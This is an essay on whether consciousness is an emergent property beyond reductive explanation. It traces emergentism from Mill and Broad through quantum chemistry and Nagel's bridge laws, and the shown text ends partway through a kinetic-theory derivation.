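# Is consciousness an emergent property that reduction cannot explain?

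## What reduction, emergence and irreducibility mean

Consciousness is having experiences, such as seeing red, feeling a pain or hearing a clarinet. Most scientists and philosophers accept that it depends on the brain, but they disagree about whether facts about the brain can explain it. Science often explains a whole by its parts, how they fit together and the laws they obey, as it does for the liquidity of water and the inheritance of traits. Reductionists expect consciousness to have such an explanation too. Emergentists think that experience appears whenever matter has the right organisation, but that nobody could predict this from the matter and its organisation alone. John Stuart Mill began the modern version of this argument in 1843, with chemical compounds in mind, and its central words, "reduction" and "emergence", have since picked up several meanings.

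### Phenomenal consciousness

Phenomenal consciousness is the technical name for experience, or what it is like for a subject to be in a state. The philosopher Thomas Nagel popularized the phrase "what it is like" in 1974. There is something it is like to smell mothballs or have a headache, but most people assume there is nothing it is like to be a brick.

The word "conscious" also has other meanings, several of which the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished from experience in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). Someone may be conscious in the sense of being awake, that is, receptive to their surroundings and able to use information from them to guide behaviour. Someone may be conscious of a noise in the sense of attending to it. A mental state may also count as conscious because the person who has it can report it.

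Wakefulness, attention and report concern what a system does, and each seems separable from experience. A person having a vivid dream has an experience without being awake or telling anyone about it. A phone displays its battery level, but hardly anyone thinks it feels its battery running down. Attention is less clear, because psychologists disagree about whether a person absorbed in a book has some faint experience of the traffic outside.

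Chalmers thought neuroscientists could explain all these abilities by their usual methods, although he expected the details to take a century or two. He complained about papers that begin with the mystery of experience and end with a theory of report, as though the theory had explained experience.

### How a reductive explanation works

To reduce one thing to another is, roughly, to show that it is nothing over and above the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* gives two readings of this definition, one about what exists and one about what explains what. Van Gulick (2001), in *Reduction, Emergence and Other Recent Options on the Mind/Body Problem*, similarly distinguished reducing things from reducing our descriptions of them, and he said that people often talk past one another because they ignore the distinction. One can hold, as he did, both that every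 mental event is a physical event and that nobody will ever derive psychology from physics.

Reducing a thing does not usually show that it is unreal. Lightning is an electrical discharge, and it is still real. Demon possession is an exception, because it turned out to be mental illness, which left no role for demons. A reduction does not have to explain things in terms of matter, either. The eighteenth-century idealist George Berkeley reduced tables and chairs to ideas in minds.

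For consciousness, the kind of reduction that matters most is reductive explanation, which shows how a phenomenon follows from its parts, their arrangement and the laws they obey. The standard illustration is the gene. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* sets out the reasoning in three lines:

1. The gene is the unit of hereditary transmission.
2. Stretches of DNA are the unit of hereditary transmission.
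3. Therefore the gene is a stretch of DNA.

Biologists established line 2 in the laboratory, and line 3 follows by logic, since two things identical with the same thing are identical with each other. Line 1 is a functional analysis, which defines a thing by what it does, so that whatever does that job counts as the thing. We know line 1 from thinking about what the word "gene" means, without needing an experiment.

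Without line 1, experiments would have shown only that DNA does a certain job, and someone could still ask whether whatever does that job is a gene. Line 1 settles that question. Chalmers said that someone who accepts the whole story of how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but protests that nobody has explained how it is a gene, is making a conceptual mistake. He thought the same was true of life and learning.

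For pain, line 1 of the recipe might be that pain is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature pull away and cry out. Neuroscientists find the brain state that fits this description, and it follows that pain is that brain state. But a person who accepts all the neuroscience can still ask why being in that state hurts, and Chalmers argued that this person isn't confused about what the words mean. If so, line 1 covers what pain does but not how it feels, and the argument can't explain the feeling. Chalmers used the term "the hard problem" for the question of why physical processes are accompanied by experience at all. The philosopher Joseph Levine had already used "the explanatory gap" for the apparent lack of any step from physical description to experience.

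The argument depends on a judgement about whether a question still makes sense, and not everyone shares that judgement. Some philosophers think that a functional analysis of pain can be correct without seeming so. Others doubt that science needs an analysis as strict as line 1. Van Gulick reported, and found plausible, the complaint that requiring such strictness creates a false choice between links that hold by logic alone and unexplained correlations, when many good explanations fall in between.

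### Dependence, causes and emergence

People who deny that the brain explains experience usually still accept that experience depends on the brain. They call this dependence supervenience, which means that there can be no difference at the higher level without a difference at the lower level. A painting's beauty supervenes on its pigments if two canvases that match in every speck of pigment could not differ in beauty. Likewise, experience supervenes on the brain if two people in exactly the same brain state could not differ in what they feel.

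Supervenience is a weaker claim than it looks, because it describes a pattern without explaining it. As Van Gulick pointed out, experience could supervene on the body even if Descartes were right that mind and body are separate substances, so long as some law kept the two correlated. Physicalism, the view that everything is physical or wholly fixed by the physical, requires more. It implies that, given the physical facts, the facts about experience could not have been different, whatever further laws there might be.

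Many philosophers want consciousness to be physical because of causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. When a hand jerks away from a hot stove, nerve impulses and muscle contractions appear to account for the whole movement. If they do, it is hard to see what a non-physical pain could have contributed.

Emergence can be weak or strong, and the weak form should not be controversial. A property of a whole is weakly emergent when it is surprising or hard to derive but follows in principle from the parts. Traffic jams are an example. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, put 22 cars on a circular road 230 metres round, with no junctions or obstacles, and asked the drivers to cruise at about 30 kilometres an hour while following the car ahead safely. Traffic flowed evenly at first, but small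 differences in the gaps between the cars began to grow, and about three minutes later five cars were caught in a jam. Although no car reversed, the jam travelled backwards round the circle at roughly 20 kilometres an hour, about the speed of jams on real highways.

No driver was told to make a jam, and no single car moves backwards, yet the jam consists only of the cars and what their drivers do. It moves backwards because cars pull away at the front while others arrive at the back. Sugiyama and colleagues had already produced such jams in mathematical models that treat each car as a particle reacting to the one in front, and they ran the experiment to test the prediction. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau ties weak emergence to this sort of derivation. The parts determine what the whole will do, but the only way to find out may be to simulate them step by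 step.

A strongly emergent property depends on the parts, but nobody could deduce it from them even in principle. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, thought that consciousness is the only clear case. He held that experience supervenes on the brain, but only because of laws of nature that connect the two, and that these laws are basic, like the fundamental laws of physics. In a world without them, a physical duplicate of a person might feel nothing.

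Bedau also requires a strongly emergent property to have causal powers of its own, including downward causation (the influence of a whole, or of a higher-level property, on its parts). Under Chalmers's definition, experience could be strongly emergent and have no effects. Both versions of strong emergence conflict with physicalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* notes that weak emergence is compatible with physicalism.

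### Unexplained, unexplainable, non-physical

Three claims run together in a great deal of writing about consciousness:

- Nobody has given a reductive explanation of it.
- Nobody could give one, even with complete knowledge of the brain. This is explanatory irreducibility.
- It is something over and above the physical parts and their arrangement. This is ontological irreducibility.

Something may be explainable even if nobody has explained it yet. Early in the twentieth century, biologists worked with genes without knowing what they were made of, but heredity turned out to have a physical explanation. Bedau allows that consciousness, too, may resist explanation only because we don't know enough.

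The comparison with heredity is limited, because early geneticists knew they were looking for whatever transmits traits. Philosophers who think experience cannot be explained usually argue that we lack even a description of a role in experience that some future discovery could fill, rather than arguing from the failures so far. The history of the gene shows that something unexplained may be explained later, but not that consciousness is such a case.

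Even if nobody could explain consciousness, it would not follow that consciousness is non-physical. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks the human mind lacks the concepts needed to understand how the brain produces experience, much as a squirrel lacks those needed to understand quantum mechanics. He still considers consciousness part of physical reality, and he allows that creatures with quite different minds might understand the connection.

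McGinn's case may concern only human limits, so a better-equipped mind might have the explanation. A second example does not depend on anyone's limits. A biographer can give evidence that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, but nobody can explain why they were the same man, because there was only ever one man. Some philosophers think that pain and a certain brain process are one thing in the same way. If they are right, pain is physical even though there is no informative account of how the process yields it.

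People who agree that there is an explanatory gap therefore still disagree about whether "unexplainable" implies "non-physical". *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'*, which denies that there is any gap in principle, lists Chalmers and the philosopher Frank Jackson, in his 1982 work, among those who drew that inference. Levine and McGinn rejected it. The inference needs an extra premise connecting what we can deduce with what exists. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Michael Tye reject even the modest claim that consciousness is so far unexplained, because they believe they have explained it.

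### The main positions

Strong emergentists hold that consciousness depends on the brain but is something additional to it, and cannot be deduced from it even in principle. Strong reductionists hold that consciousness can be analysed into functions and fully explained by them, so they accept line 1 of the gene argument for experience as well. Weak reductionists reject line 1 for experience. They hold that consciousness is identical with a physical process, but that no one can informatively break it down into non-conscious elements. Panpsychists hold that experience, or some simple forerunner of it, is already present in the basic constituents of matter, so they don't have to explain how it arises from ingredients that wholly lack it.

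The remaining view is that science rests on experience. On this view, scientists reach public, observer-independent knowledge through objectification, which means starting from what subjects experience and setting aside whatever varies between them. It is then a mistake to expect this knowledge to account for the experience it started from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism* describes an early, related attempt by the reductionist philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried in 1928 to translate all language into the language of immediate experience. He soon came to prefer a language of objects in space and time, largely under the influence of his colleague Otto Neurath, because observers cannot check one another's statements about private experience.

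## Emergentism from Mill to Broad, 1843–1925

The difficulty of finding experience in a description of matter is older than the word "emergence". In *The Principles of Philosophy, or the Monadology* (1714), the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a thinking, feeling machine large enough to walk around inside, like a mill. A visitor would find parts pushing one another, but nothing to explain a perception. In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond made a similar argument in *Ignoramus et ignorabimus*, a lecture to a congress of scientists in Leipzig. He supposed that we could calculate the position and motion of every atom in a brain, past or future, as astronomers do for the planets. He said we would then completely understand a dreamless sleeper, but not the first faint image of a dream, and that no progress in science would ever change that.

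Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to simple substances, which have no parts, and never to a machine. According to Stewart Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, the mill passage depends on inferring that what we cannot conceive cannot happen naturally, and a materialist can reject that inference. Du Bois-Reymond did not make it. He said that if someone reassembled Caesar atom by atom as he stood at the Rubicon, the copy would have Caesar's ambitions and memories, though even the mind that arranged the atoms could never understand why. He thought that the brain completely determines experience but does not explain it, whereas he expected perfect knowledge of the atoms to explain the body's other workings. The emergentists thought that experience was not the only thing that resisted such explanation, and they looked for other examples first in chemistry.

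### Mill's chemistry and Lewes's word

In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), Mill asked when we can predict what several causes will do together from what each does alone. We can do this with forces. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other. Even when a drain empties a reservoir as fast as a stream fills it, each has its full effect, and the level stays the same because the effects cancel. Mill called the principle that causes combine in this way the composition of causes.

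Chemical combination breaks the rule. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead (a sweet, poisonous salt) is not the taste of acetic acid added to the taste of lead. Chemists therefore had to try each new combination to see what would happen. Mill called the new laws that apply in such cases "heteropathic" and thought living bodies had still more of them. He argued that nobody could predict that a tongue can taste just from knowing all about gelatine and fibrin, two substances in it.

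Mill supported his example of the tongue with a principle of logic, that no elementary fact can appear in a conclusion unless it was already in the premises. The principle is sound, but it supports his example only if tasting is an elementary fact. If tasting were a complicated job done by many parts, like telling the time, a description of the parts might imply it without mentioning it.

Mill did not think chemistry would always be unpredictable. An effect that is not the sum of other effects can still follow from them by some rule, as a traffic jam follows from how drivers react to the car in front. John Dalton had found one such rule for the proportions in which elements combine. Mill hoped chemists would find others relating the qualities of a compound to those of its elements, so that they could predict a compound's qualities before making it.

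Mill had no such hope for sensations. He thought nature must have at least as many ultimate laws as we have distinguishable sensations. Physicists might discover that one kind of motion comes before every sensation of white, and this would be a real advance. They would still need a law stating that this motion produces white, and they could not derive that law from laws about motion alone or about red.

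The critic and philosopher George Henry Lewes introduced the term "emergent" in *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875). Physicists already used "resultant" for the combined effect of several forces. Lewes kept that word for effects in which each component's contribution can be traced, and called an effect "emergent" when it is unlike its components and cannot be reduced to their sum or difference.

### Alexander's levels and Morgan's evolution

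In *The Clue to Quality*, a chapter of *Space, Time and Deity* (1920), Samuel Alexander extended the idea from chemistry to the whole of nature. He began with the mind because he thought its relation to the brain was the easiest case and would clarify the others. He argued that a conscious process and the brain process that goes with it are a single process, which the person who has it "enjoys" from inside and a physiologist "contemplates" from outside. In his view, a process in the nervous system has the new quality of consciousness when it is complex enough and connected in the right way with the rest of the brain, and no knowledge of the physiology would let anyone predict this.

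Alexander thought that the same thing happens at every level. In his view, space-time is the basic stuff, and matter, life and mind emerge from it in turn, each with a quality that the level below lacks. The next quality after mind would be deity, which has not yet emerged. He held that we should accept each new quality as a fact that has no explanation, an attitude he called "natural piety", a phrase from Wordsworth. But natural piety gives us no way to tell which facts we should accept like this. An investigator who had accepted the inheritance of traits in this way would have had no reason to look for DNA.

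Alexander denied that consciousness is an idle by-product of the brain. His evidence was that the brain process that carries a thought never continues unchanged without the thought. This evidence is weaker than he supposed, because a by-product would also stop only when the process producing it changed, as an engine's noise stops only when something in the engine changes.

The psychologist and zoologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan made emergence a theory of natural history in *Emergent Evolution* (1923). He held that evolution is mostly gradual but occasionally produces new kinds of relation, first chemical, then living, then conscious, that nobody could have predicted from what came before. He also thought that physical events run a different course in a living body because life is present. This is a much stronger claim than unpredictability, because it implies that predictions based on laws of physics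 learned from lifeless things would be wrong for particles inside a living one. Morgan believed that God's activity lay behind the whole process, whereas Alexander placed deity at its end.

### Broad's three kinds of theory

In *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925), C. D. Broad explained what makes a property emergent more exactly than Alexander or Morgan had. In the chapter "Mechanism and its Alternatives", he asked why different kinds of thing behave so differently and distinguished three ways of answering.

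According to the theory of a special component, two things behave differently because one contains an ingredient that the other lacks. Silver chloride, for example, behaves differently from common salt because it contains silver instead of sodium. The biologist Hans Driesch explained life this way, proposing that an "entelechy" directs the matter in a living body and is missing from a corpse. Broad thought this logically possible but very unsatisfactory. Chemists had isolated many elements and could move a group of atoms from one compound to another and watch the properties change, but nobody had isolated an entelechy or revived a corpse by transferring one from a living man.

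Emergence and mechanism both do without the extra ingredient. On either theory the same components can make up a living thing or a dead one, and the arrangement makes the difference. Broad separated the two theories by asking what somebody could deduce. Suppose a whole consists of the constituents A, B and C in a relation R, which he wrote as R(A, B, C). A characteristic property of that whole is emergent if:

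- every whole with constituents of those kinds, in that kind of relation, has the property;
- A, B and C can also occur in wholes with a different kind of relation;
- nobody could deduce the property, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes that are not of the form R(A, B, C).

A mechanist accepts all of this except the claim about deduction. So for Broad, the same parts in the same arrangement always have the same emergent properties.

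### Taps, clocks and silver chloride

Broad showed that even a mechanist can never work out what a whole does simply by knowing what its parts do. Suppose one tap delivers 10 litres a minute when it runs alone and another delivers 15. It does not follow logically that they will deliver 25 together. If both draw on the same pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open. If one runs hot and the other cold, each may deliver its usual amount and the total may still not be 25, because the volume changes when hot and cold water mix.

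To predict a whole, then, we need to know how the parts behave separately and how their behaviour combines, and we can learn how it combines only by observation. This is true even of forces. A body that one force would move at 3 miles an hour and another, at right angles, at 4 miles an hour will move at 5 under both. Nobody could deduce this from the laws of each force alone, and the resulting motion does not literally contain the other two as parts. We think we deduce the result from the parts because the rule for combining forces is so familiar that we forget we are using it.

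Mechanism therefore needs a general rule of combination, which we can learn from some wholes and apply to others. We have such a rule for clocks, so someone who has never seen a clock can say exactly what one will do if they know how springs and rigid bodies behave and how its parts fit together. Broad said chemists had no such rule for silver chloride. They knew no general law giving the properties of any compound from those of its elements. Nor did they have one law for all silver compounds and another for all chlorine compounds that together would give the properties of silver chloride. They had to study samples of silver chloride, and what they learned applied only to other samples of it.

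One could object that silver has always had the property of forming silver chloride, so the compound contains nothing new. Broad replied that this only describes the same facts in different words. We can credit each element with countless hidden properties that appear only when it combines with a particular element, or we can say that we lack the law of combination. Either way, we can learn what the elements will do together only by combining them.

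Broad wisely qualified his claims about chemistry with "so far as we know". Within a few years, quantum theory began to supply the general law that he said was missing. He called it very probable that atoms consist of electrically charged particles, and he said that if all the particles obey one set of laws and combine in one way, then the properties of every element and compound follow in theory. His definition of emergence did not require chemistry to contain any examples of it.

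If there are emergent properties, Broad said, nature forms a hierarchy of orders. A "trans-ordinal" law connects one order with the one above it. Under such a law, things of the lower order have a new property when arranged in a certain way, and this fact has no further explanation. If living bodies are one of these orders, the law that matter of a certain composition and structure can reproduce might be trans-ordinal. The beating of the heart might still follow mostly from ordinary physics and chemistry, and weight would work the same way in a cat as in a stone.

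Broad saw nothing unscientific in such laws. Once someone has discovered one, people can use it to make predictions and design experiments, as with any other law. They differ only in that nobody can discover one without first observing an instance. He also pointed out that chemists had made great progress while many of them scoffed at the idea that all elements consist of one kind of stuff.

Broad preferred an emergentist account of life, but his reason is not very good. Mechanists compare organisms to machines, and every machine whose origin we know goes back to a designer, so he thought a consistent mechanist would need a god to make the first organism. An emergentist could suppose that matter naturally tends to form organisms. But natural selection, which he did not discuss at this point, can produce complicated organisms from simpler ones without a designer, so the only remaining difficulty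 is the origin of the first things that could reproduce. Broad admitted that his objection was not conclusive. He also allowed that any behaviour of a living thing or a chemical that looks emergent may look so only because we don't know the fine structure or are bad at the mathematics.

### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks, so that our ignorance and bad mathematics would not affect the question. If the properties of compounds are emergent, the archangel, like us, must examine silver chloride to learn its properties.

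Broad took a textbook description of ammonia as his example. If mechanism is true of chemistry, the archangel could work out, without ever having come across the gas, that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through a mixture of them, that the compound has three atoms of hydrogen to one of nitrogen, and that it dissolves readily in water. He could also predict changes in the lining of the nose and in the olfactory nerves, but he would not know that these come with any smell, or with ammonia's pungent smell in particular, unless he smelled it or somebody told him.

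In Broad's view, the smell of ammonia is emergent even if everything else about ammonia is mechanical. He called laws "trans-physical" if they connect the arrangement and motion of particles with "secondary qualities" such as colours, smells and warmth. He thought a trans-ordinal law about breathing might prove unnecessary when we know more, but trans-physical laws would always be needed.

His argument starts from a difference between qualities and behaviour. To say that a thing combines with acid is to describe how it interacts with other things, but it would make sense to call the thing red even if it were alone in the universe. Breathing is a kind of movement, and since people can predict a clock's movements from its structure, nobody can rule out predicting breathing in the same way.

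Colours are different because of how we come by our ideas of them. We can describe a motion that nobody has ever seen by giving its direction and speed, but we can't describe sky-blue in a similar way. Broad thought that nobody could form the idea of that shade by reflecting on colour in general or on other shades. Someone who knew that colours go with vibrations of some sort would still be unable to predict that this particular vibration goes with sky-blue.

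Denying that objects are coloured does not help either. Some people hold that the red is on the surface of the pillar-box, others that it is there only while somebody is looking, and others that the box merely seems red. If the box merely seems red, its particles might obey purely mechanical laws among themselves. But its seeming red to somebody is also part of the world, so a complete account must include the law by which the particles and a suitable observer together bring this about.

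Frank Jackson later put a human being in the archangel's position with his story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never seen any.

### Does the archangel settle it?

Broad's list of qualities is too long. He counted temperature among those that no law about motion could yield, but in a simple gas the temperature a thermometer measures depends on the average energy of the molecules' motion. The archangel could predict every reading, but not that anything feels warm. The same goes for colour, if we mean the light that a surface reflects. Broad partly allowed for this by speaking of the "appearance" of qualities as well as their existence. Once we remove what instruments measure, the argument is about experience and no longer about matter in general.

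Broad may also have exaggerated the number of separate laws. David Hume had suggested in the eighteenth century that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. If so, the shades are less isolated from one another than Broad thought, and a few observations might be enough to predict many others. But this would not help the archangel, who has never smelled anything and so has no similar smells to work from.

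If we agree that Broad's archangel would fail to deduce what a smell is like, then smells are emergent in Broad's sense, because Broad defined emergence by what one can deduce. But this does not prove that the smell is something extra in the world, since the smell and an event in the nose and brain might still be one thing, as Twain and Clemens were one man.

Broad argued against this much later in the book. Suppose that whenever someone is aware of a red patch, a certain movement of molecules occurs in the brain. We can ask whether the movement is swift or slow, straight or circular, but it is nonsense to ask this about the awareness. It is also nonsense to ask whether the movement is clear or confused, though we can ask this about the awareness. He concluded that being aware of red and being a molecular movement are two characteristics, not one characteristic with two names.

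But Broad himself had a good reply to this sort of reasoning. A few pages later he considered the claim that no event could be both mental and material, since it is absurd to speak of a circular thought an inch across. He replied that such talk may sound odd only because we know the mental side of the event by having it and the material side, if at all, through a physiologist's roundabout inferences. He used this to show that one event could have both characteristics. Someone who thinks there is only one characteristic can use the same point to explain why questions about the movement sound like nonsense when we ask them about the awareness.

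Broad had a stronger argument against the behaviourists, who wanted to define perception by what the body does. A compass needle moves in a regular way when a magnet comes near it, so a behaviourist definition would give us no reason to doubt that the needle perceives the magnet. Hardly anyone believes that it does, and Broad said this is because perceiving involves sensation, which we doubt the needle has. The example refutes simple definitions, but it does not show that a much more elaborate pattern of behaviour and internal processing, like a person's, would also occur without sensation.

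At the end of the book, Broad arrived at "Emergent Materialism", the view that some things are purely material and that mental characteristics emerge in certain complicated arrangements of matter. He thought it extremely improbable that all matter has feeling of the simplest kind, because everything we have any ground for calling sentient is a living organism made up of millions of molecules. He also saw no advantage in the idea, because he thought the higher mental capacities would still have to emerge from the simpler ones. He accepted Emergent Materialism only if we set aside the evidence of psychical research, which he took seriously. Taking that evidence into account, he preferred to say that the mind emerges from the combination of the brain and something else, which might last for some time after the body dies.

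## The decline of emergentism and the reductionist programme, 1925–1974

Broad's best example of emergence outside the mind was the chemical compound. He said in 1925 that chemists had no general rule for deriving a compound's properties from those of its elements. Two years later, physicists used such a rule to derive some properties of a molecule.

### The hydrogen molecule

Hydrogen gas consists of atoms joined in pairs. Physicists could picture how charged atoms attract each other, but they struggled to explain why two neutral hydrogen atoms should stick together. In *Wechselwirkung neutraler Atome und homöopolare Bindung nach der Quantenmechanik* (1927), Walter Heitler and Fritz London asked how the energy of two hydrogen atoms changes as their nuclei come closer. The atoms attract each other if the energy falls and repel each other if it rises.

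They started from the quantum-mechanical description of the electron in a single hydrogen atom. When two atoms are far apart, electron 1 may belong to nucleus *a* and electron 2 to nucleus *b*, or the other way round, with the same energy. Because the electrons cannot be told apart in quantum mechanics, the description of the pair must either add the two arrangements or subtract one from the other. If we add them, the energy falls as the atoms approach until the nuclei are a certain distance apart, then rises if they come closer, so the atoms can form a molecule at that distance. If we subtract them, the atoms repel each other at every distance.

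The electrons' spin, which can take two values, determines which of these happens. Two electrons can form the bond only if their spins are opposite. This follows from the exclusion principle, which Wolfgang Pauli had found by studying single atoms. Heitler and London showed that because the two electrons in a helium atom already have opposite spins, the principle leaves two helium atoms with only a repelling combination. The same reasoning explains why hydrogen atoms pair up, why helium atoms stay single and why a third hydrogen atom does not join the pair.

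Heitler and London's first numbers were rough, partly because they could only estimate one of the quantities they needed. They wrote that they wanted insight into the bond more than accurate values. But by 1933, according to *The Physical Origin of Covalent Bonding* (2014), James and Coolidge had calculated the molecule's binding energy to within 0.6 kilocalories per mole, out of a total of about 109.

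Broad had called a property emergent if nobody could deduce it from complete knowledge of the components in isolation or in other wholes. Heitler and London used only knowledge of that sort: the hydrogen atom, the electrical forces between charges, and a principle that physicists had learned from other atoms. So the bond in the hydrogen molecule is not emergent in Broad's sense. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws needed for "the whole of chemistry" were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. Broad's archangel, who can do any calculation, could solve them.

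Broad's mathematical archangel would still not know what ammonia smells like. But the emergentists had presented consciousness as one emergent quality among many, and the others began to seem calculable in principle, even if nobody had yet done the calculations. Anyone who still thought experience was emergent had to explain why it was an exception.

### How much of chemistry follows from physics

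Philosophers of chemistry still dispute whether Dirac was right. Robin Hendry, in *Prospects for Strong Emergence in Chemistry*, points out that ethanol and dimethyl ether contain the same atoms (two carbon, six hydrogen and one oxygen) in different arrangements. The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, depends only on which nuclei and electrons are present, so it is the same for both substances. To calculate ethanol's properties, chemists first put the nuclei roughly where they already know them to be. Hendry concludes that the evidence for strong emergence in chemistry is at least as good as the evidence for reduction.

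Eric Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure, Emergence and Chemical Bonding*, accepts the problem but rejects the conclusion. He draws on work in the foundations of physics which holds that a molecule's possible structures coexist, as quantum states can, until the molecule interacts with its surroundings or someone observes it. Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert argued similarly in 2020 that the puzzle about structure is the measurement problem, the question of how quantum systems come to have definite properties. If they are right, a solution to that problem will also explain why a molecule has a shape.

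Another complaint is that quantum mechanics does not settle what a bond is. Harry Sticker (2026), in *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation*, lists four ways of analysing bonds that can give incompatible descriptions of the same molecule in the same quantum state. This is less damaging to Dirac than Hendry's problem, because people who use different analyses can agree about what the electrons are doing and differ only about which part of it to call a bond.

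### Why emergentism declined

Brian McLaughlin, in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992), argued that scientific advances ended the movement and that it rested on no philosophical mistake. On his reading, the emergentists believed in fundamental forces that particles exert only when arranged in certain ways, such as in a living body. He thought such forces could have existed. Emergentism "went wrong for deep empirical reasons", he wrote, because quantum mechanics and the discoveries it made possible left nothing for these forces to explain.

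Most philosophers who write about emergence have accepted this history, but Maxime Hilbert and Olivier Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* (2025), say it is mostly wrong. They searched the literature of the period and found people who welcomed quantum mechanics, but nobody who treated it as a serious problem for emergentism. The entomologist W. M. Wheeler told a philosophy congress at Harvard in 1926 that quantum theory was one sign that scientists were recognising emergence. Niels Bohr, one of the theory's founders, wrote in 1933 that biologists must take the existence of life as a starting point that they cannot explain.

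McLaughlin cited two philosophers as evidence that others had seen the conflict, and Hilbert and Sartenaer checked both citations. In 1958, Herbert Feigl had called the reduction of biology to quantum physics a "risky and speculative guess". Ernest Nagel had said only that quantum theory explains how solids absorb heat.

Hilbert and Sartenaer did find a great deal of philosophical criticism. From 1924 on, reviewers called the idea of emergence incoherent. In 1929 Charles Baylis complained that emergence was so common as to be trivial, since almost anything gains or loses properties when it becomes part of something else. Alexander's "natural piety" offended the logical empiricists, who wanted to unify the sciences and rid philosophy of untestable claims. Theirs became the most influential movement in the philosophy of science, and emergentism came back in the 1960s and 1970s, as their influence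 faded.

This is good evidence about what people wrote, and McLaughlin offered little to counter it, but it is weaker evidence that physics played no part. Logical empiricists expected the sciences to unite partly because they could see some sciences already uniting, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry* notes that the leading reductionists took chemistry as their model case. The decline was also slower than either account may suggest. In *The Status of Emergence* (1942), the philosopher Paul Henle still described emergence as a generally accepted corollary of evolution.

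For the question of consciousness, whether the criticisms of emergentism were sound matters more than whom they persuaded. The success of quantum chemistry deprived emergentists of a parallel case but did not affect the argument about smells. Some of the philosophical criticisms, if sound, would also rule out emergent experience.

### Pepper's dilemma

The most ambitious of these came from Stephen Pepper, in *Emergence* (1926). He supposed that scientists describe the lower level by measurable quantities, or variables, and laws relating them. If something new emerges, either the old variables follow a new law or there are new variables.

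Pepper argued that if the old variables followed a new law, so that particles moved differently inside a living body, we would have been wrong about the law for particles. The correct law would be a lower-level law covering particles both inside and outside living bodies.

Suppose instead that there is a new variable, such as the intensity of a pain. If no law relates it to the old variables, it makes no difference to anything in the physical world, and Pepper called such a thing an epiphenomenon. If some law does, we can work out its value from the old variables, and he concluded that it belongs among them and so is not emergent.

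Paul Meehl and Wilfrid Sellars showed in *The Concept of Emergence* (1956) that the argument fails because being able to work out a property from lower-level properties doesn't make it one of them. If nerve activity fixes how much a burn hurts, and the pain fixes how fast the hand moves, we can write a formula that predicts the hand's speed from nerve activity without mentioning pain. It doesn't follow that the pain is nerve activity, or that it does nothing. We can likewise predict whether a lamp is lit from the position of its switch without mentioning the current, but the current is not the switch, and the lamp would be dark without the current.

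Pepper's treatment of new laws is not much better. Broad would have accepted a law for particles that contained a special clause for living bodies, which is roughly what he meant by a trans-ordinal law. Meehl and Sellars concluded that only evidence could show whether anything is emergent. Hilbert and Sartenaer see Pepper's dilemma as an early version of Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, which relies on causal closure and is harder to answer.

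### Emergence relative to a theory

Other critics kept the word "emergence" but changed its meaning. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), held that explaining something means deducing it from laws and a description of the circumstances. They accordingly called a property of a whole emergent, relative to a theory and a list of facts about the parts, if nobody can deduce it from the two together. On this definition, it makes no sense to call a property emergent without saying relative to what, and a property may stop being emergent when scientists find a better theory.

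For example, nineteenth-century theory implied that warming any solid by one degree should take about the same amount of heat per atom at any temperature. Diamond at room temperature needs far less, and all solids need less as they get very cold. Quantum theory explains both facts. As Ernest Nagel pointed out in 1952, the thermal properties of solids follow from the properties of their parts in quantum theory but not in the older theory.

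Whether we can deduce a property depends as much on which facts we start with as on the theory we use. If we list, among the properties of hydrogen, that it forms a transparent liquid with oxygen, we can immediately deduce that water is transparent. Broad had made the same point about silver chloride.

This definition suits chemistry well, but it doesn't address Broad's question about smells, which was whether any theory of particles, however good, would let us deduce them. We can always make a smell deducible by adding to our theory a law linking it to particular events in the brain. The smell is then not emergent relative to the enlarged theory, but the new law is the kind of unexplained connection that Broad said we would always need. The reductionists therefore had to say which connecting laws count as part of a reduction.

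### Bridge laws and temperature

Ernest Nagel (no relation to Thomas Nagel) gave the best-known account of reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He said that one theory reduces to another if we can deduce the first theory's laws from the second's. Often the first theory contains terms that the second lacks, so the deduction also needs statements connecting the two vocabularies, which philosophers call bridge laws.

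His main example was heat. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a thin gas. The theory that a gas consists of moving molecules says nothing about temperature, but it does imply something about pressure:

1. Put N molecules, each of mass m, in a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule that moves towards one wall at speed u and bounces back at the same speed changes its momentum by 2mu.
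2. It hits that wall again after crossing the box and returning, which takes a time of 2L/u. On average, then, it pushes on the wall with a force of 2mu divided by 2L/u, or mu²/L.
3. Adding up all N molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives the pressure: p = Nm × (average of u²) / V, where V is the volume of the box, L³.
4. The molecules move in all directions equally, so the average of u² is a third of the average of v², where v is a molecule's full speed. Since a molecule's kinetic energy is ½mv², it follows that pV = ⅔N × (mean kinetic energy).

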